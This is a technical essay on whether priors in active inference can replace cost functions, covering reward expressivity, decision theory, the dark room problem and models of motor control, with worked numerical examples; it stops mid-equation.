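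A prior works equally well once it covers velocity. A Gaussian over $\omega$ with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gives the clockwise speed a surprisal 8 higher than the anticlockwise speed. A designer could also describe steps from one position to the next instead of velocity. With four stops on the wire, a prior could give each anticlockwise step a probability of 0.9 and each clockwise step 0.1. A cost function could assign 0.11 to an anticlockwise step and 2.30 to a clockwise one.

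Clark is right that points and paths are different, but the difference is between describing states and describing trajectories, and costs and priors can each describe either. Friston and Ao compare a value function over states with a prior over motion, which gives the prior an advantage from the start. By their own equations, $V$ is the logarithm of a distribution over states, so a prior over states would also leave the circulating part of the motion undetermined.

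Writing a figure of eight shows the same thing. The pen crosses the middle twice, each time in a different direction, so a flow that gives each position a single velocity can't draw the shape, even if it has a circulating part. The state must also include something like the pen's velocity or the time since the stroke began. With time included, the cost can be the squared distance between the pen and where it should be at that moment, an approach engineers call tracking. The exponential translation turns this cost into a Gaussian prior over the pen's path. Clark may still find the prior a more natural way to describe a path, but the designer has to supply the same path either way.

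### What researchers have proved about rewards

Computer scientists have studied a similar question about *Markov rewards*, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. These are state costs with the sign reversed.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some Markov reward. For example, the designer can assign a cost of 0 to the action the policy would take in each state and a cost of 1 to every other action. So if a prior makes an agent follow such a policy, some cost function also makes the agent follow it.

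The difficulties begin when a task allows several ways of behaving, or ranks them. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

In one of their examples, an agent on a grid must keep moving in the same direction, which can be any of the four. The state is the agent's current cell. Suppose that always going right and always going up are both optimal from every starting cell. Then in every cell, both moves have the lowest sum of immediate cost and cost-to-go, so the agent can go right in one cell and up in the next without increasing its total cost. A Markov reward that makes all the straight policies optimal therefore also makes turning optimal.

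A trajectory cost can express this task by charging 0 for a straight trajectory and 1 for any other. Adding the last direction to the state also works, as adding the count of crossings did in the notebook example. A prior over whole trajectories can put all its probability on the straight ones. But a prior made of transitions between cells can't express the task, for the same reason as the reward: the probability of each move can't depend on how the agent reached the cell. If every direction has a probability of 1/4, the prior gives five moves in the same direction a probability of 1/256. Friston's first agent of 2012 used a prior made of transitions, although its states could have included the last direction.

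Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues devised an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, testing 200 sets per setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

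Attitudes to risk are also hard to express with Markov rewards. Someone might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe this preference by applying a function with diminishing returns, such as the square root, to the total reward. The guaranteed reward then scores 2.24, while the gamble averages 1.66. Skalse and Abate proved that no Markov reward can reproduce such a function over all possible trajectories, at least when each step of delay reduces a reward by no more than half. A trajectory cost can, because it can be defined as the negative square root of the total reward.

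Some tasks cannot be specified by either trajectory costs or priors over trajectories. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses one of the counterexamples from Abel and colleagues, in which the task requires ranking one policy above another even though they differ only in a state that neither reaches. Both policies produce the same trajectories, so nothing that depends only on trajectories can distinguish them.

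Skalse and Abate give a more practical example, the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". A trajectory shows what the agent did, but not what it could have done. In a known environment, the designer can list the states from which the agent can't return and give them a high cost or a low prior probability, but a new environment needs a new list.

### Scoring trajectories and scoring distributions

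To assess Clark's claim fairly, we should compare a prior over trajectories with a cost on trajectories. Much of what we need is in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023), which compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, the paper proves whether the first can express every ranking of policies that the second can, in every environment with finitely many states and actions.

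One of the 17 gives each trajectory an arbitrary score and ranks policies by their average score. This is a trajectory cost with the sign reversed, and it can express more than Markov rewards can. But it can't express the goal of making a particular trajectory happen at least 50% of the time, with no preference among higher probabilities. Any score that makes 50% better than 40% also makes 80% better than 60%.

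A more general method scores the whole distribution over trajectories that a policy produces. It can express the 50% goal by assigning 1 to distributions that reach the threshold and 0 to all others.

Subramani and colleagues don't list priors over trajectories as a separate method, but we can work out where they belong. A maximiser scores each trajectory by $\ln P(\tau)$ and ranks policies by their average score. If every trajectory has a positive probability, this is equivalent to using the trajectory cost $-\ln P(\tau)$, so the prior can't specify any goal that a trajectory cost can't. A matcher ranks policies by a KL divergence, which depends on the policy's whole distribution over trajectories. Any extra expressive power must come from matching, or from another rule that uses more than an average score.

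The 70/30 mixture of grips from the earlier example is a goal that matching can express and an expected cost can't. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent picks up the cup by the handle. Its expected cost is

$$q\,C_{\text{handle}} + (1-q)\,C_{\text{rim}}$$

This is a straight line in $q$. If the handle costs less, the best $q$ is 1, and if the rim costs less, the best $q$ is 0. If the costs are equal, every mixture is optimal, including 70/30, so no choice of costs makes 70/30 the only optimum. The divergence from a 70/30 prior, by contrast, is 0 at $q = 0.7$, 0.09 at $q = 0.5$ and 0.36 at $q = 1$.

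The same reasoning applies to any number of trajectories, because expected cost is always linear in their probabilities. For instance, no cost makes an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors strictly best against an opponent whose play is fixed. The argument assumes that the world responds the same way whatever mixture the agent uses. If the opponent knows the agent's policy and adapts to it, an ordinary cost on losing makes the even mixture strictly best, since the opponent can exploit any other mixture.

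A designer might instead try to get the mixture by treating ten reaches as one trajectory. The cost could be the square of the difference between 7 and the number of times the agent uses the handle. This makes seven uses in ten strictly best, but it gives the agent no reason to choose at random. An agent that uses the handle seven times and then the rim three times has a cost of 0, while one that makes an independent 70/30 choice each time has an expected cost of 2.1, because its number of handle uses varies.

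Adding a penalty for departing from a default can make 70/30 the unique optimum. With an even default and a temperature of 1, this happens when the rim's cost is 0.85 higher than the handle's. The result agrees with matching because the exponential translation minimises the same sum of average cost and penalty. Whether this sum still counts as a cost function depends on the definition, since it contains a cost for each trajectory but the agent no longer minimises only the average of those costs.

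The ability to prefer a mixture is an advantage only if there is good reason to want a mixture for its own sake. Subramani and colleagues connect this to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. For a finite set of trajectories, an average score can represent someone's preferences between gambles exactly when those preferences satisfy four axioms. Preferring the 70/30 mixture to both the handle and the rim violates the independence axiom, under which someone who likes the handle at least as much as the rim should also like the certainty of the handle at least as much as any gamble between the two. Subramani and colleagues ask whether reasonable objectives can violate the axioms. If they can't, no reasonable agent would have the additional goals that matching can express.

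Matching can't express the goal of achieving the desired trajectory at least 50% of the time, because only one distribution has zero divergence from a given prior. If the prior gives that trajectory a probability of 0.5, a policy that achieves it 80% of the time has a divergence of 0.19 and counts as worse than one that achieves it exactly 50% of the time.

Matching a prior can't express the simple goal that more success is always better. As with the cup on the lit table, a matcher can prefer a policy that sometimes fails to one that always succeeds. A prior that rules out failure doesn't help, because every policy that could fail then has the same infinite divergence. An expected cost can rank these policies. So for matching, the other half of Clark's claim is also false, because a cost function can specify some goals that no prior can.

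### Paperclips and infinite sums

Even a maximiser can have a cost function with no corresponding prior. The exponential translation fails if the weights have an infinite sum.

In one of Christiano's versions of the goal "maximize paperclips", each extra paperclip makes a world 10% more likely. Worlds with 0, 1, 2 and 3 paperclips then have weights of 1, 1.1, 1.21 and 1.33, and the weights keep growing with the number of paperclips. If that number has no limit, the weights sum to infinity, so no probability distribution has these ratios.

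With a large but finite limit, the distribution exists, but the ten highest allowed counts together have about 61% of the probability. Raising the limit moves that 61% to higher counts, so the probability of any particular count falls towards zero and the distribution does not converge to a fixed distribution.

A base distribution can fix this, but only if its probabilities fall fast enough as the number of paperclips grows. Suppose that by default each additional paperclip makes a world 20% less likely, so the average number is 4. Multiplying these default probabilities by Christiano's weights makes each additional paperclip reduce the probability by 12%. The sum is now finite and the average is 7.3. But if each additional paperclip makes a world only 5% less likely by default, the product still grows by 4.5% per paperclip, so the sum is infinite and the goal has no prior.

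The probabilities in a Poisson distribution, which often describes counts of random events, fall fast enough for both strengths of preference that Christiano mentioned. Suppose the default is a Poisson distribution with an average of 10 paperclips. If each paperclip makes a world 10% more likely, the agent's prior is a Poisson distribution with an average of 11. If each paperclip makes a world twice as likely, the average is 20.

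No single base distribution works for every utility function, though. For any base distribution $p_0$ that allows unlimited numbers of paperclips, a designer can set the utility of $n$ paperclips to $-\lambda \ln p_0(n)$. The factor multiplying $p_0(n)$ is then $1/p_0(n)$, so every number gets the same weight and the sum is infinite.

The cost function also has a difficulty if an agent could make any number of paperclips, because one more would always be better and no option would be best. But it still ranks worlds with 5, 10 and 200 paperclips, and gambles between them, so an agent with a limited set of plans can choose the best one.

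A maximiser can do the same with the weights alone, since it only compares ratios. A world with 200 paperclips has about 73 million times the weight of a world with 10, whether or not the weights have a finite sum. Statisticians call weights without a finite sum an *improper prior*. An agent can use one to compare plans, but not to assign probabilities to outcomes. An agent that acts by predicting a paperclip count and then fulfilling the prediction would therefore have no distribution to predict from.

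Modest goals can have the same problem. If the wire were straight and endless instead of circular, a cost on velocity alone would give equal weight to every position along its infinite length, so no probability distribution over positions and velocities would match it. A prior over trajectories from a known starting point would still exist, because it requires only a distribution over the bead's velocity at each moment.

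## Keeping beliefs and goals apart when both are probabilities

An agent whose goal is a prior still needs probabilities to predict what will happen. The two uses can conflict, because what people want often differs from what they expect. If one distribution has to serve both purposes, it may predict inaccurately or misrepresent the goal.

### The complete class theorem

By the complete class theorem, every admissible decision rule is optimal for at least one pair of prior and cost function. Friston and colleagues connect the theorem to the replacement of costs by priors, but it doesn't show that an agent can do without costs. Every pair includes a cost function, and even testing whether a rule is admissible means comparing its costs with those of other rules. If every outcome had the same cost, every rule would be optimal whatever the prior, and the prior would not influence behaviour.

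The theorem's prior describes something the agent doesn't control, such as whether a patient is already ill, whereas Friston's prior describes the changes of state that the agent will bring about. Friston and colleagues write that "in one sense" replacing costs with priors resolves the duality between them. It does so only because their agent acts to make its prior come true, an assumption the theorem doesn't contain.

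### Treating a rare disease

Suppose a patient has a disease with probability 0.01, and failing to treat it costs 200 times as much as treating a healthy person. A cautious agent knows this probability and these costs. A pessimistic agent thinks both mistakes cost the same, but believes the patient is ill with probability 0.67.

| | Cautious agent | Pessimistic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of disease | 0.01 | 0.67 |
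| Cost of a missed case | 200 | 1 |
| Cost of a false alarm | 1 | 1 |
| Expected cost of not treating | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| Expected cost of treating | 0.99 | 0.33 |

Both agents treat the patient, because for each of them not treating has about twice the expected cost of treating. This figure is the same for both because the pessimistic agent's odds of disease are 200 times higher than the other agent's, while its cost ratio is 200 times lower.

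They also respond to tests in the same way. Suppose a negative result is half as likely in an ill patient as in a healthy one. By Bayes' rule, the result halves each agent's odds of disease. The ratio of expected costs falls from 2.02 to 1.01, so both agents still treat. A second, independent negative result lowers it to 0.51, so neither treats. No test result for this patient could make the two agents choose differently from each other.

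A change in the stakes could make the two agents act differently. Suppose a new cure for late-stage disease makes a missed case no worse than a false alarm. The cautious agent updates its costs and stops treating, since the patient is almost certainly healthy. The pessimistic agent keeps treating because its costs were already equal. A designer could make the agents agree again by dividing the pessimistic agent's odds of disease by 200, but this would mean changing a belief about the patient's health because missed cases had become less harmful.

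The agents also give different forecasts. Of 1,000 such patients, the cautious agent predicts that 10 will be ill, and the pessimistic agent predicts about 670. Once the hospital's records show that the true figure is 10, the pessimistic agent should lower its probability to 0.01, and with equal costs it will then stop treating. The prior can therefore stand in for the cost only if the designer prevents the agent from revising the 0.67 in response to such evidence.

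### Probability and desirability in Jeffrey's theory

The two agents can be told apart by their forecasts, but it isn't clear that they always could be by their choices alone. In Leonard Savage's 1954 decision theory, their choices are enough. If each agent must choose between a prize if the patient is ill and the same prize if the patient is healthy, the pessimistic agent bets on illness and the cautious agent bets on health. This test assumes that the prize is worth the same in both cases, which may be false, since money might matter more to a patient who needs expensive care.

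Richard Jeffrey's theory, published in 1965, doesn't make this assumption. The agent ranks propositions, such as "the patient recovers" or "I treat the patient", according to how much it would like to learn that they were true. Each proposition $A$ has a probability $P(A)$ and a desirability $V(A)$, which is an average over the possible worlds $w$ in which $A$ is true:

$$V(A) = \sum_{w \in A} \frac{P(w)}{P(A)}\,V(w)$$

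The mathematician Ethan Bolker found the conditions under which a ranking has a representation of this kind, and worked out how much the ranking leaves undetermined. If $P$ and $V$ represent an agent's preferences, so do

$$P'(A) = P(A)\,\big(cV(A)+d\big), \qquad V'(A) = \frac{aV(A)+b}{cV(A)+d}$$

for any numbers with $ad - bc > 0$ that keep every $P'(A)$ positive and the total probability at 1.

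For example, suppose a patient's condition may improve, stay the same or worsen. With $a = 1$, $b = 0$, $c = 0.5$ and $d = 1$, the formulas give:

| Outcome | $P$ | $V$ | $P'$ | $V'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Stays the same | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Worsens | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |

In the $P$ and $V$ columns, improvement and decline are equally likely, and the decline is as bad as the improvement is good. In the $P'$ and $V'$ columns, a decline is less likely than an improvement, but three times as bad as the improvement is good. Yet both versions rank every proposition in the same order. "It improves or stays the same" has a desirability of 0.33 in one and 0.29 in the other, so both rank it below "it improves" and above "it stays the same". "It improves or worsens" has a desirability of 0 in both, so it ties with "it stays the same".

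The reason is similar to the one in the disease example. With these numbers, the transformation preserves the product of probability and desirability, which is −0.25 for a decline in both versions. In the disease example, the ratio between such products stayed the same for two mistakes, while here the two versions agree on every proposition the agent ranks. Offering the agent bets doesn't help distinguish the versions, because in Jeffrey's theory a bet is another proposition for the agent to rank.

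So preferences alone don't fix probability and desirability separately, unless desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, in which case $c$ must be zero. To separate them in other cases, the philosopher James Joyce proposed adding the agent's judgements about which of two propositions is more probable.

This ambiguity lends only limited support to replacing costs with priors. Probabilities can represent some of what desirabilities represent, but not all of it. The condition $ad - bc > 0$ ensures that $V'$ ranks propositions in the same order as $V$, so if an agent prefers some propositions to others, no choice of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ can make them all equally desirable.

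### Unlikely goals and rare disasters

An agent can also go wrong if the probabilities it uses contain its goals. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, discusses the proposal that an outcome's utility is the logarithm of its prior probability. If the agent also uses this prior as its forecast, then whatever is probable must be good. Gershman's counterexample is a person born into poverty, who may be very likely to lack basic goods even though lacking them is not good.

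If one person in a hundred gets a certain cancer and one in a hundred wins a certain prize, both events have a surprisal of 4.6 nats. An agent that used its forecasts as its goals would avoid the prize as much as the cancer.

One possible defence is evolutionary. Gershman notes that ancestors who spent much time in bad states would have been less likely to reproduce, so evolution may have given us the belief that such states are improbable. Whether people's beliefs and preferences coincide in this way is an empirical question, and Gershman cites a 2012 chapter on it written with Nathaniel Daw. Gershman thinks the result may be only "Bayesian decision theory in disguise" if a theorist can choose probabilities to fit the utilities.

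In *The utilitarian brain*, Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues (2023) argue that expectations and goals differ in ordinary decisions. A routine cancer test will usually find no cancer, but its designers should still accept many false alarms to avoid missing a case. Researchers testing a hypothesis often do the opposite, limiting the rate of false positives to 5% but allowing up to 20% of real effects to go undetected, because a false discovery can waste a lot of later work. To explain both practices, we need to know how bad each mistake is as well as how likely it is.

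People can also pursue goals they expect to miss. Hemmatian and colleagues mention people who have died for hopeless political ideals, and students who study for an exam they will probably fail. An ideal with zero probability has infinite surprisal, so an agent that avoided surprising outcomes would avoid it above all else.

A defender could answer that "expect" has a special meaning here, and that evolution has led us to expect good grades and good health. Hemmatian and colleagues reply that what the student wants would still differ from what the student actually expects, and that such a broad notion of expectation would make the theory nearly impossible to test. They don't apply this criticism to models that have a separate distribution for preferences.

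### Separate distributions for forecasts and preferences

Most recent active inference agents store their beliefs and preferences separately, even though both are probabilities. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum describe the standard agent's matrices in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*. Matrix A contains the probability of each observation in each state, B contains the probabilities of moving between states, and C contains the preferred observations. If an agent prefers red to blue but finds only blue, it can revise A to predict blue and leave C unchanged, so it still prefers red.

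A separate preference distribution also solves the exam problem. Suppose a student predicts a 10% chance of passing without studying and a 30% chance with studying, and their preference distribution gives passing a probability of 0.95. The KL divergence of the prediction from the preference is 2.38 without studying and 1.50 with it. The student therefore studies, while correctly predicting that failure is more likely.

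Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) argue in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* that such agents have desires in the everyday sense. The mathematics may not contain a term called "desire", but it does have terms for what an agent wants and how strongly. The student's goal is to pass, and the gap between 0.95 and 0.05 indicates how much passing matters. Smith and colleagues distinguish these decision models from active inference models of movement, which may not need desires at all.

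Whether separate distributions give up the original reduction depends on what we think the reduction was. Junker and colleagues believe that separate distributions do give it up. They call a theory of action *Humean*, after the philosopher David Hume, if it explains actions by beliefs together with desires that are not themselves beliefs. In their view, matrix C functions as a desire because it guides choices and doesn't change when the agent learns about the world.

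Defenders sometimes answer that the contents of C are still prior beliefs. Junker and colleagues quote a 2022 textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston, which describes the agent's preference for a course of action as a belief about what it will do and encounter. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* also treats goals as prior beliefs, though it then calls them "goals". Junker and colleagues respond that a "belief" in this literature is only a probability distribution. Whether it works like an everyday belief depends on how the agent uses it.

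This seems right, since C amounts to a cost function in logarithmic form. The reduction only gives goals and beliefs a common mathematical form, which lets the agent measure goals and information in the same units. An agent that predicts failure and prefers success still needs two distributions over the same outcomes, just as an ordinary agent needs both a forecast and a cost function.

A belief about one's own behaviour can be a partial exception. A student who has decided to study can predict that they will study and then make the prediction true. But the prediction comes from comparing the two plans, and that comparison already depended on the preference for passing.

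### The dark room

An agent that only wants to avoid surprise could stay in a dark, quiet room. Nothing unpredictable would happen there, but the agent would eventually starve. Critics call this the dark room problem, and it is the best-known objection to explaining action as minimising surprise.

The usual reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the entropy of the states an agent visits from their long-run surprise under its model. People have prior beliefs that make hunger and thirst surprising, so a long stay in a dark room would surprise most of them too. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that it might not surprise a bat. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a book review, gives much the same answer to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith,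 who had repeated the objection.

However, whether this reply works depends on how the agent uses its prior. Suppose a person's prior gives darkness a probability of 0.05 and divides the remaining 0.95 equally among ten kinds of experience outside. Staying in the room has a surprisal of 3.00 at every moment. Going out, where all ten experiences are equally likely, has an average surprisal of 2.35, so the person leaves.

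Now suppose the prior divides the same 0.95 equally among a hundred kinds of experience. Each has a probability of only 0.0095, so the average surprisal outside rises to 4.66. The person stays in the dark room, where it is 3.00. Making darkness improbable is therefore not always enough to get the agent out, because each experience outside may be even less probable. A person who matched the prior instead of minimising average surprisal would go out in both cases, because the KL divergence from the prior is 0.05 outside and 3.00 in the room.

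Another reply to the dark room problem is that an agent should minimise surprise over the long run. Seth, Millidge and colleagues gave this reply in *Curious Inferences*, in answer to the psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone, who had revived the problem in 2020. Leaving the room may cause more prediction errors at first, but the agent learns about the world and can predict it better later. They say expected free energy captures this benefit by rewarding information.

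But an agent that could stay in the room forever would have no later errors to prepare for. Knowing about the outside world would reduce its surprise only if it had some other reason to go there. The reward for information can still make it leave, but that reward is separate from minimising surprise. It would disappear once the agent had learned everything it could, and then only the agent's preferences could keep it outside.

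Sun and Firestone also argued that people do many things, such as riding rollercoasters and reading poetry, for neither survival nor useful information. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain these in detail. They don't consider this a failure, because they regard the free energy principle as a framework for producing testable models, such as models of eye movements, rather than as a testable hypothesis itself.

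This raises what *The Problems with Prediction* calls the problem of triviality. If a theorist can explain any behaviour by adding a prior that expects it, the theory may not rule anything out. For example, the theorist can say that a person who leaves a dark room expected light, and that a person who stays expected darkness. As with a cost function, the explanation is informative only if the same prior also predicts something new.

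Even a well-supported prior has to be fairly detailed. Spurrett (2012) points out in *What is to be done?* that an agent that expects to forage still has to decide where and how to forage, and must weigh foraging against reproducing and avoiding predators. To settle such trade-offs, the prior has to specify how much danger is worth accepting for a given amount of food, as a cost function would.

Smith and colleagues simulated an active inference agent that left a dark room for different reasons, and used the simulations to distinguish a drive for information from a drive for reward. The results support the view that an active inference agent can avoid the dark room, but the simulated agent had desires.

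### Predictions as desires

Some supporters of predictive processing still favor a single kind of mental state. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) argue in *Controlled optimism* that there is no essential difference between goals and predictions. On this view, an agent leaves the dark room because it optimistically predicts, for example, that it won't be hungry, and keeps that prediction until its actions make it true.

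Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that one prediction can't be a belief and a desire at the same time. A belief should change to fit the world, while a desire should lead the agent to change the world. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. In predictive processing, the direction depends on *precision*, the weight the brain gives to a prediction relative to sensory evidence.

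Suppose a person's hand is 30 cm from a mug, and the brain predicts that the hand is already there. If the prediction has 99 times the precision of the senses, the brain estimates that the hand is 0.3 cm from the mug. This prediction can drive the arm forward. But if someone knocks the hand back by 5 cm, the estimate changes by only half a millimetre. If the prediction and the senses had equal precision, the estimate would be 15 cm, which is neither the hand's actual distance from the mug nor the intended one.

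Yon and colleagues point out that people notice and correct such disturbances while reaching. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises the same difficulty about speech, because speakers monitor the results of their movements as they speak. Yon and colleagues accept that strong predictions may explain how the spinal cord turns commands into movements, but not that every level of the brain works this way.

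A prior over trajectories can avoid the problem in the hand example because it assigns probabilities to positions at different times. It can give high probability to the hand being 30 cm from the mug now and at the mug in one second. The senses can then fully update the belief about the present position while the belief about the future position stays fixed. Friston's 2012 agent with a prior over its final state had this structure.

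But giving the goal a date doesn't help the student who expects to fail. The forecast and the desire concern the same exam on the same day, and one distribution can give passing only one probability. Yon and colleagues describe similar conflicts in which some people with addiction feel a strong compulsion to take a drug they expect to be unrewarding, and some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to do things they believe will have no effect.

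The philosopher Colin Klein raised a related problem about learning. Junker and colleagues explain it with the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". To make someone look for water, this prediction must persist through long periods of thirst without drinking, which ordinary Bayesian learning would count as evidence against it. Yet the person should drop it after learning that the water is contaminated. The prediction could include an exception for contaminated water, but a realistic agent would need a huge number of such exceptions. An agent with desires separate from its beliefs could stop wanting the water.

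Clark replied to critics in 2020 that desires are predictions of what we would observe if we acted, and that the precision of a prediction determines how strongly it motivates us. Junker and colleagues object that something must determine which predictions get high precision. If that depends on what the person wants, the explanation still relies on desire. They also ask how the agent could choose between two options with equally precise predictions, like a donkey between two identical bales of hay. This is a weaker argument for desires, because a donkey that wants both bales equally has the same problem. Junker and colleagues themselves suggest that breaking the tie may require an intention, distinct from both belief and desire.

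In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) defends the single-state view by defining desire as a series of inferences that starts with the agent's general emotional state and ends with the precision of particular plans. This gives desire a place in active inference without treating it as a simple forecast. But if the agent can want one outcome and predict another, it still has to represent the difference somewhere.

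Storing goals and forecasts separately isn't enough to preserve that difference. The agent must also learn them in different ways. Junker and colleagues discuss a model by Noor Sajid and colleagues in which an agent comes to prefer whatever it observes most often. They compare the agent to a traveller who orders at random from a menu, happens to eat spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, and decides that spaghetti must be a favourite. In the simulations, when the agent met obstacles more often than its goal, it learned to seek the obstacles.

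The agent that prefers red would have the same problem if it learned its preferences by counting. Suppose it starts with the equivalent of 9 observations of red and 1 of blue, so red has a preferred probability of 0.9. After 90 more observations, all blue, the preferred probability of red falls to 9/100, or 0.09. The agent now prefers blue, although nothing has happened to make blue better. Junker and colleagues quote the philosopher David Lewis's remark that "any values can go with any credences". This agent started with values that differed from its credences, and lost them by treating its observations as evidence about what it wanted.

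## Whether cost functions are too hard to compute during action

Even if a cost function and a prior specify the same goal, one might be easier to use during a movement. Clark thinks priors are easier, and Mohan and Morasso (2011), in *Passive motion paradigm*, argue similarly against optimal control for human and robot arms.

The argument begins with the degrees of freedom problem, which is that a body has more joints than a task needs, so many different movements would reach the goal. A cost function selects one of them, but to find it the agent must solve an optimality equation such as Bellman's. In a changing world the agent doesn't have time to do this, and nobody has convincingly explained how neurons would do it. An agent that has to act quickly therefore needs another method.

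Few people dispute the first two steps. *Computational Mechanisms of Sensorimotor Control* (Franklin and Wolpert, 2011) reports that the human body has around 600 muscles and over 200 joints. A simple model of the arm has seven joint angles, but the position and orientation of the hand take only six numbers, so the elbow can swing while the hand stays still. The rest of the argument depends on which cost function the agent uses and when it does the computation.

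### Three cost functions for reaching

In 1985 Tamar Flash and Neville Hogan proposed that people move the hand in the way that minimises jerk. Franklin and Wolpert find this unattractive as an explanation, although it fits the data well. They see no reason for the nervous system to minimise jerk, and doing so would seem to require measuring the third derivative of position and summing it over the movement. The model also doesn't specify which joints to use, and it is hard to extend to a task like a tennis serve.

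The computation is easier than this suggests, because the problem has an exact solution. For a reach that starts and ends at rest, the share of the distance the hand has covered after a fraction $\gamma$ of the total time is

$$s(\gamma) = 10\gamma^3 - 15\gamma^4 + 6\gamma^5$$

According to the minimum-jerk formula, in a 30 cm reach that lasts one second, the hand has moved 3 cm after a quarter of a second, 15 cm after half a second and 27 cm after three quarters. An agent with this formula needs only a few multiplications at each moment and never has to measure jerk. Someone had to solve the minimisation problem once to derive the formula, but the agent doesn't have to solve it during a movement.

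In 1989, Yoji Uno and colleagues proposed a different cost based on how quickly the torques at the joints change. Torques depend on the arm's posture and the masses of its segments, so there is no comparable formula for the best movement, and a computer has to search for it numerically. Both models plan the whole movement in advance. Todorov points out in *Optimality principles in sensorimotor control* that such models often predict average behaviour accurately but leave little for the brain areas involved in online control to do.

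Optimal feedback control gives those areas more to do. *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (Todorov and Jordan, 2002) introduced the theory, with a cost function that combines accuracy and effort. The theory produces a rule for turning the agent's current estimate of its state into a motor command, rather than producing a fixed movement. This is the hardest of the three to compute in general, because the rule must cover every state the body might get into.

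### Why the equation is hard

Solving Bellman's equation on a grid of states takes an enormous number of cells, even for one arm. The state of an arm with seven joints consists of seven angles and seven speeds. With ten values for each of the fourteen variables, the grid has $10^{14}$ cells. A computer that handled a billion cells per second would need about 28 hours to visit each one once.

It would also have to compare the available actions in every cell. If each joint can push one way, push the other way or relax, there are $3^7$, or 2,187, combinations. A single pass over all cells and actions would then take about seven years. For a body with 200 joints and one angle per joint, there would be $10^{400}$ cells.

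Computing the best action in every state, including states the arm will never be in, is clearly impossible during a reach, and it would be impossible beforehand too. But this counts against cost functions only if no method that requires less computation is good enough.

### Reflexes in place of an inverse model

A *forward model* predicts the result of a motor command. An *inverse model* finds a command that would produce a desired result. Since many commands can produce the same result, the inverse problem usually has no unique answer. Clark argues for active inference partly on the grounds that it needs no separate inverse model, because reflexes in the spinal cord convert the desired result into motor commands.

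*Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, by Parr, Ramstead and Friston, describes how a reflex turns the brain's prediction of a sensation into movement. Sensory fibres carry signals about a muscle's length, and how fast it is changing, to the spinal cord, where they are compared with the brain's prediction. The difference drives a motor neuron that makes the muscle contract. If the brain predicts a length of 28 cm and the muscle is 30 cm long, the reflex generates whatever force is needed to shorten it to 28 cm.

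*Modeling motor control in continuous-time Active Inference* (Priorelli, Maggiore and colleagues, 2023) traces this idea to cybernetics and to ideomotor theory, which holds that people select actions by thinking of their effects. The idea also resembles the equilibrium point hypothesis, which dates from the 1960s and explains a movement as a shift in the posture at which the muscles balance.

However, a reflex solves a very small inverse problem. The sensory fibre and the motor neuron serve the same muscle, so the right response to a muscle that is too long is always to contract it. The brain still has to work out which muscle lengths would put the hand on the cup, and the extra joints make this difficult. In active inference, the agent finds these lengths by inverting its generative model, so the inverse problem becomes part of perception.

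A load also keeps the muscle from reaching its predicted length. Suppose a reflex produces 5 newtons of force for every centimetre of difference between the predicted and actual length, and holding a cup takes 5 newtons. The muscle will stay 1 cm longer than predicted, because the reflex produces no force once the prediction is correct. The brain could predict a shorter muscle, but then it must know the load. It could also make the reflex ten times stronger, reducing the error to 1 mm. In active inference, the strength of a reflex depends on the precision of the prediction, and Parr and colleagues suggest that overestimating this precision causes the exaggerated reflexes seen after damage to the brain's descending motor pathways.

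Delays in sensing and muscle response affect every theory of movement. Franklin and Wolpert report that the fastest stretch reflex takes 10 to 40 milliseconds and an involuntary response to something seen takes 110 to 150. Muscles may need another 25 milliseconds to build up force. Parr and colleagues propose that the nervous system represents velocity and acceleration along with position, so it can estimate the current position from a delayed signal. For example, if a signal from 0.1 seconds ago puts the hand at 10 cm, with a velocity of 50 cm/s and an acceleration of 100 cm/s², the hand should now be at 15.5 cm.

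Optimal feedback control deals with delays in much the same way, using a forward model to estimate the present state. In an experiment that Franklin and Wolpert describe, researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the cerebellum while participants slowly moved an arm, just before they had to reach for a target. The errors suggested that participants had planned the reach from where the hand had been 140 milliseconds earlier. This supports forward models, which both theories include.

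An agent can have a cost function without a separate inverse model, though supporters of active inference usually say that optimal control needs both. *Embodied skillful performance* lists an inverse model as one of optimal control's three modules, along with a forward model and a state estimator. But Franklin and Wolpert contrast optimal feedback control with inverse models, because optimal feedback control does not need a desired state for each moment. Parr and colleagues, who support active inference, compare it to model predictive control, an engineering method that uses a forward model and normally a cost function.

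### The marionette

In Mohan and Morasso's *passive motion paradigm*, the brain simulates a force that pulls the hand towards the target, instead of searching for the best movement. The joints of a simulated body yield to this force, just as a marionette's elbow and shoulder follow when you pull its hand by a string, without anyone calculating their angles. The brain then sends the resulting movement to the real muscles.

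The method has three equations:

$$F = K(x_{\text{target}} - x), \qquad T = J^{\top}F, \qquad \dot q = \Gamma(t)\,A\,T$$

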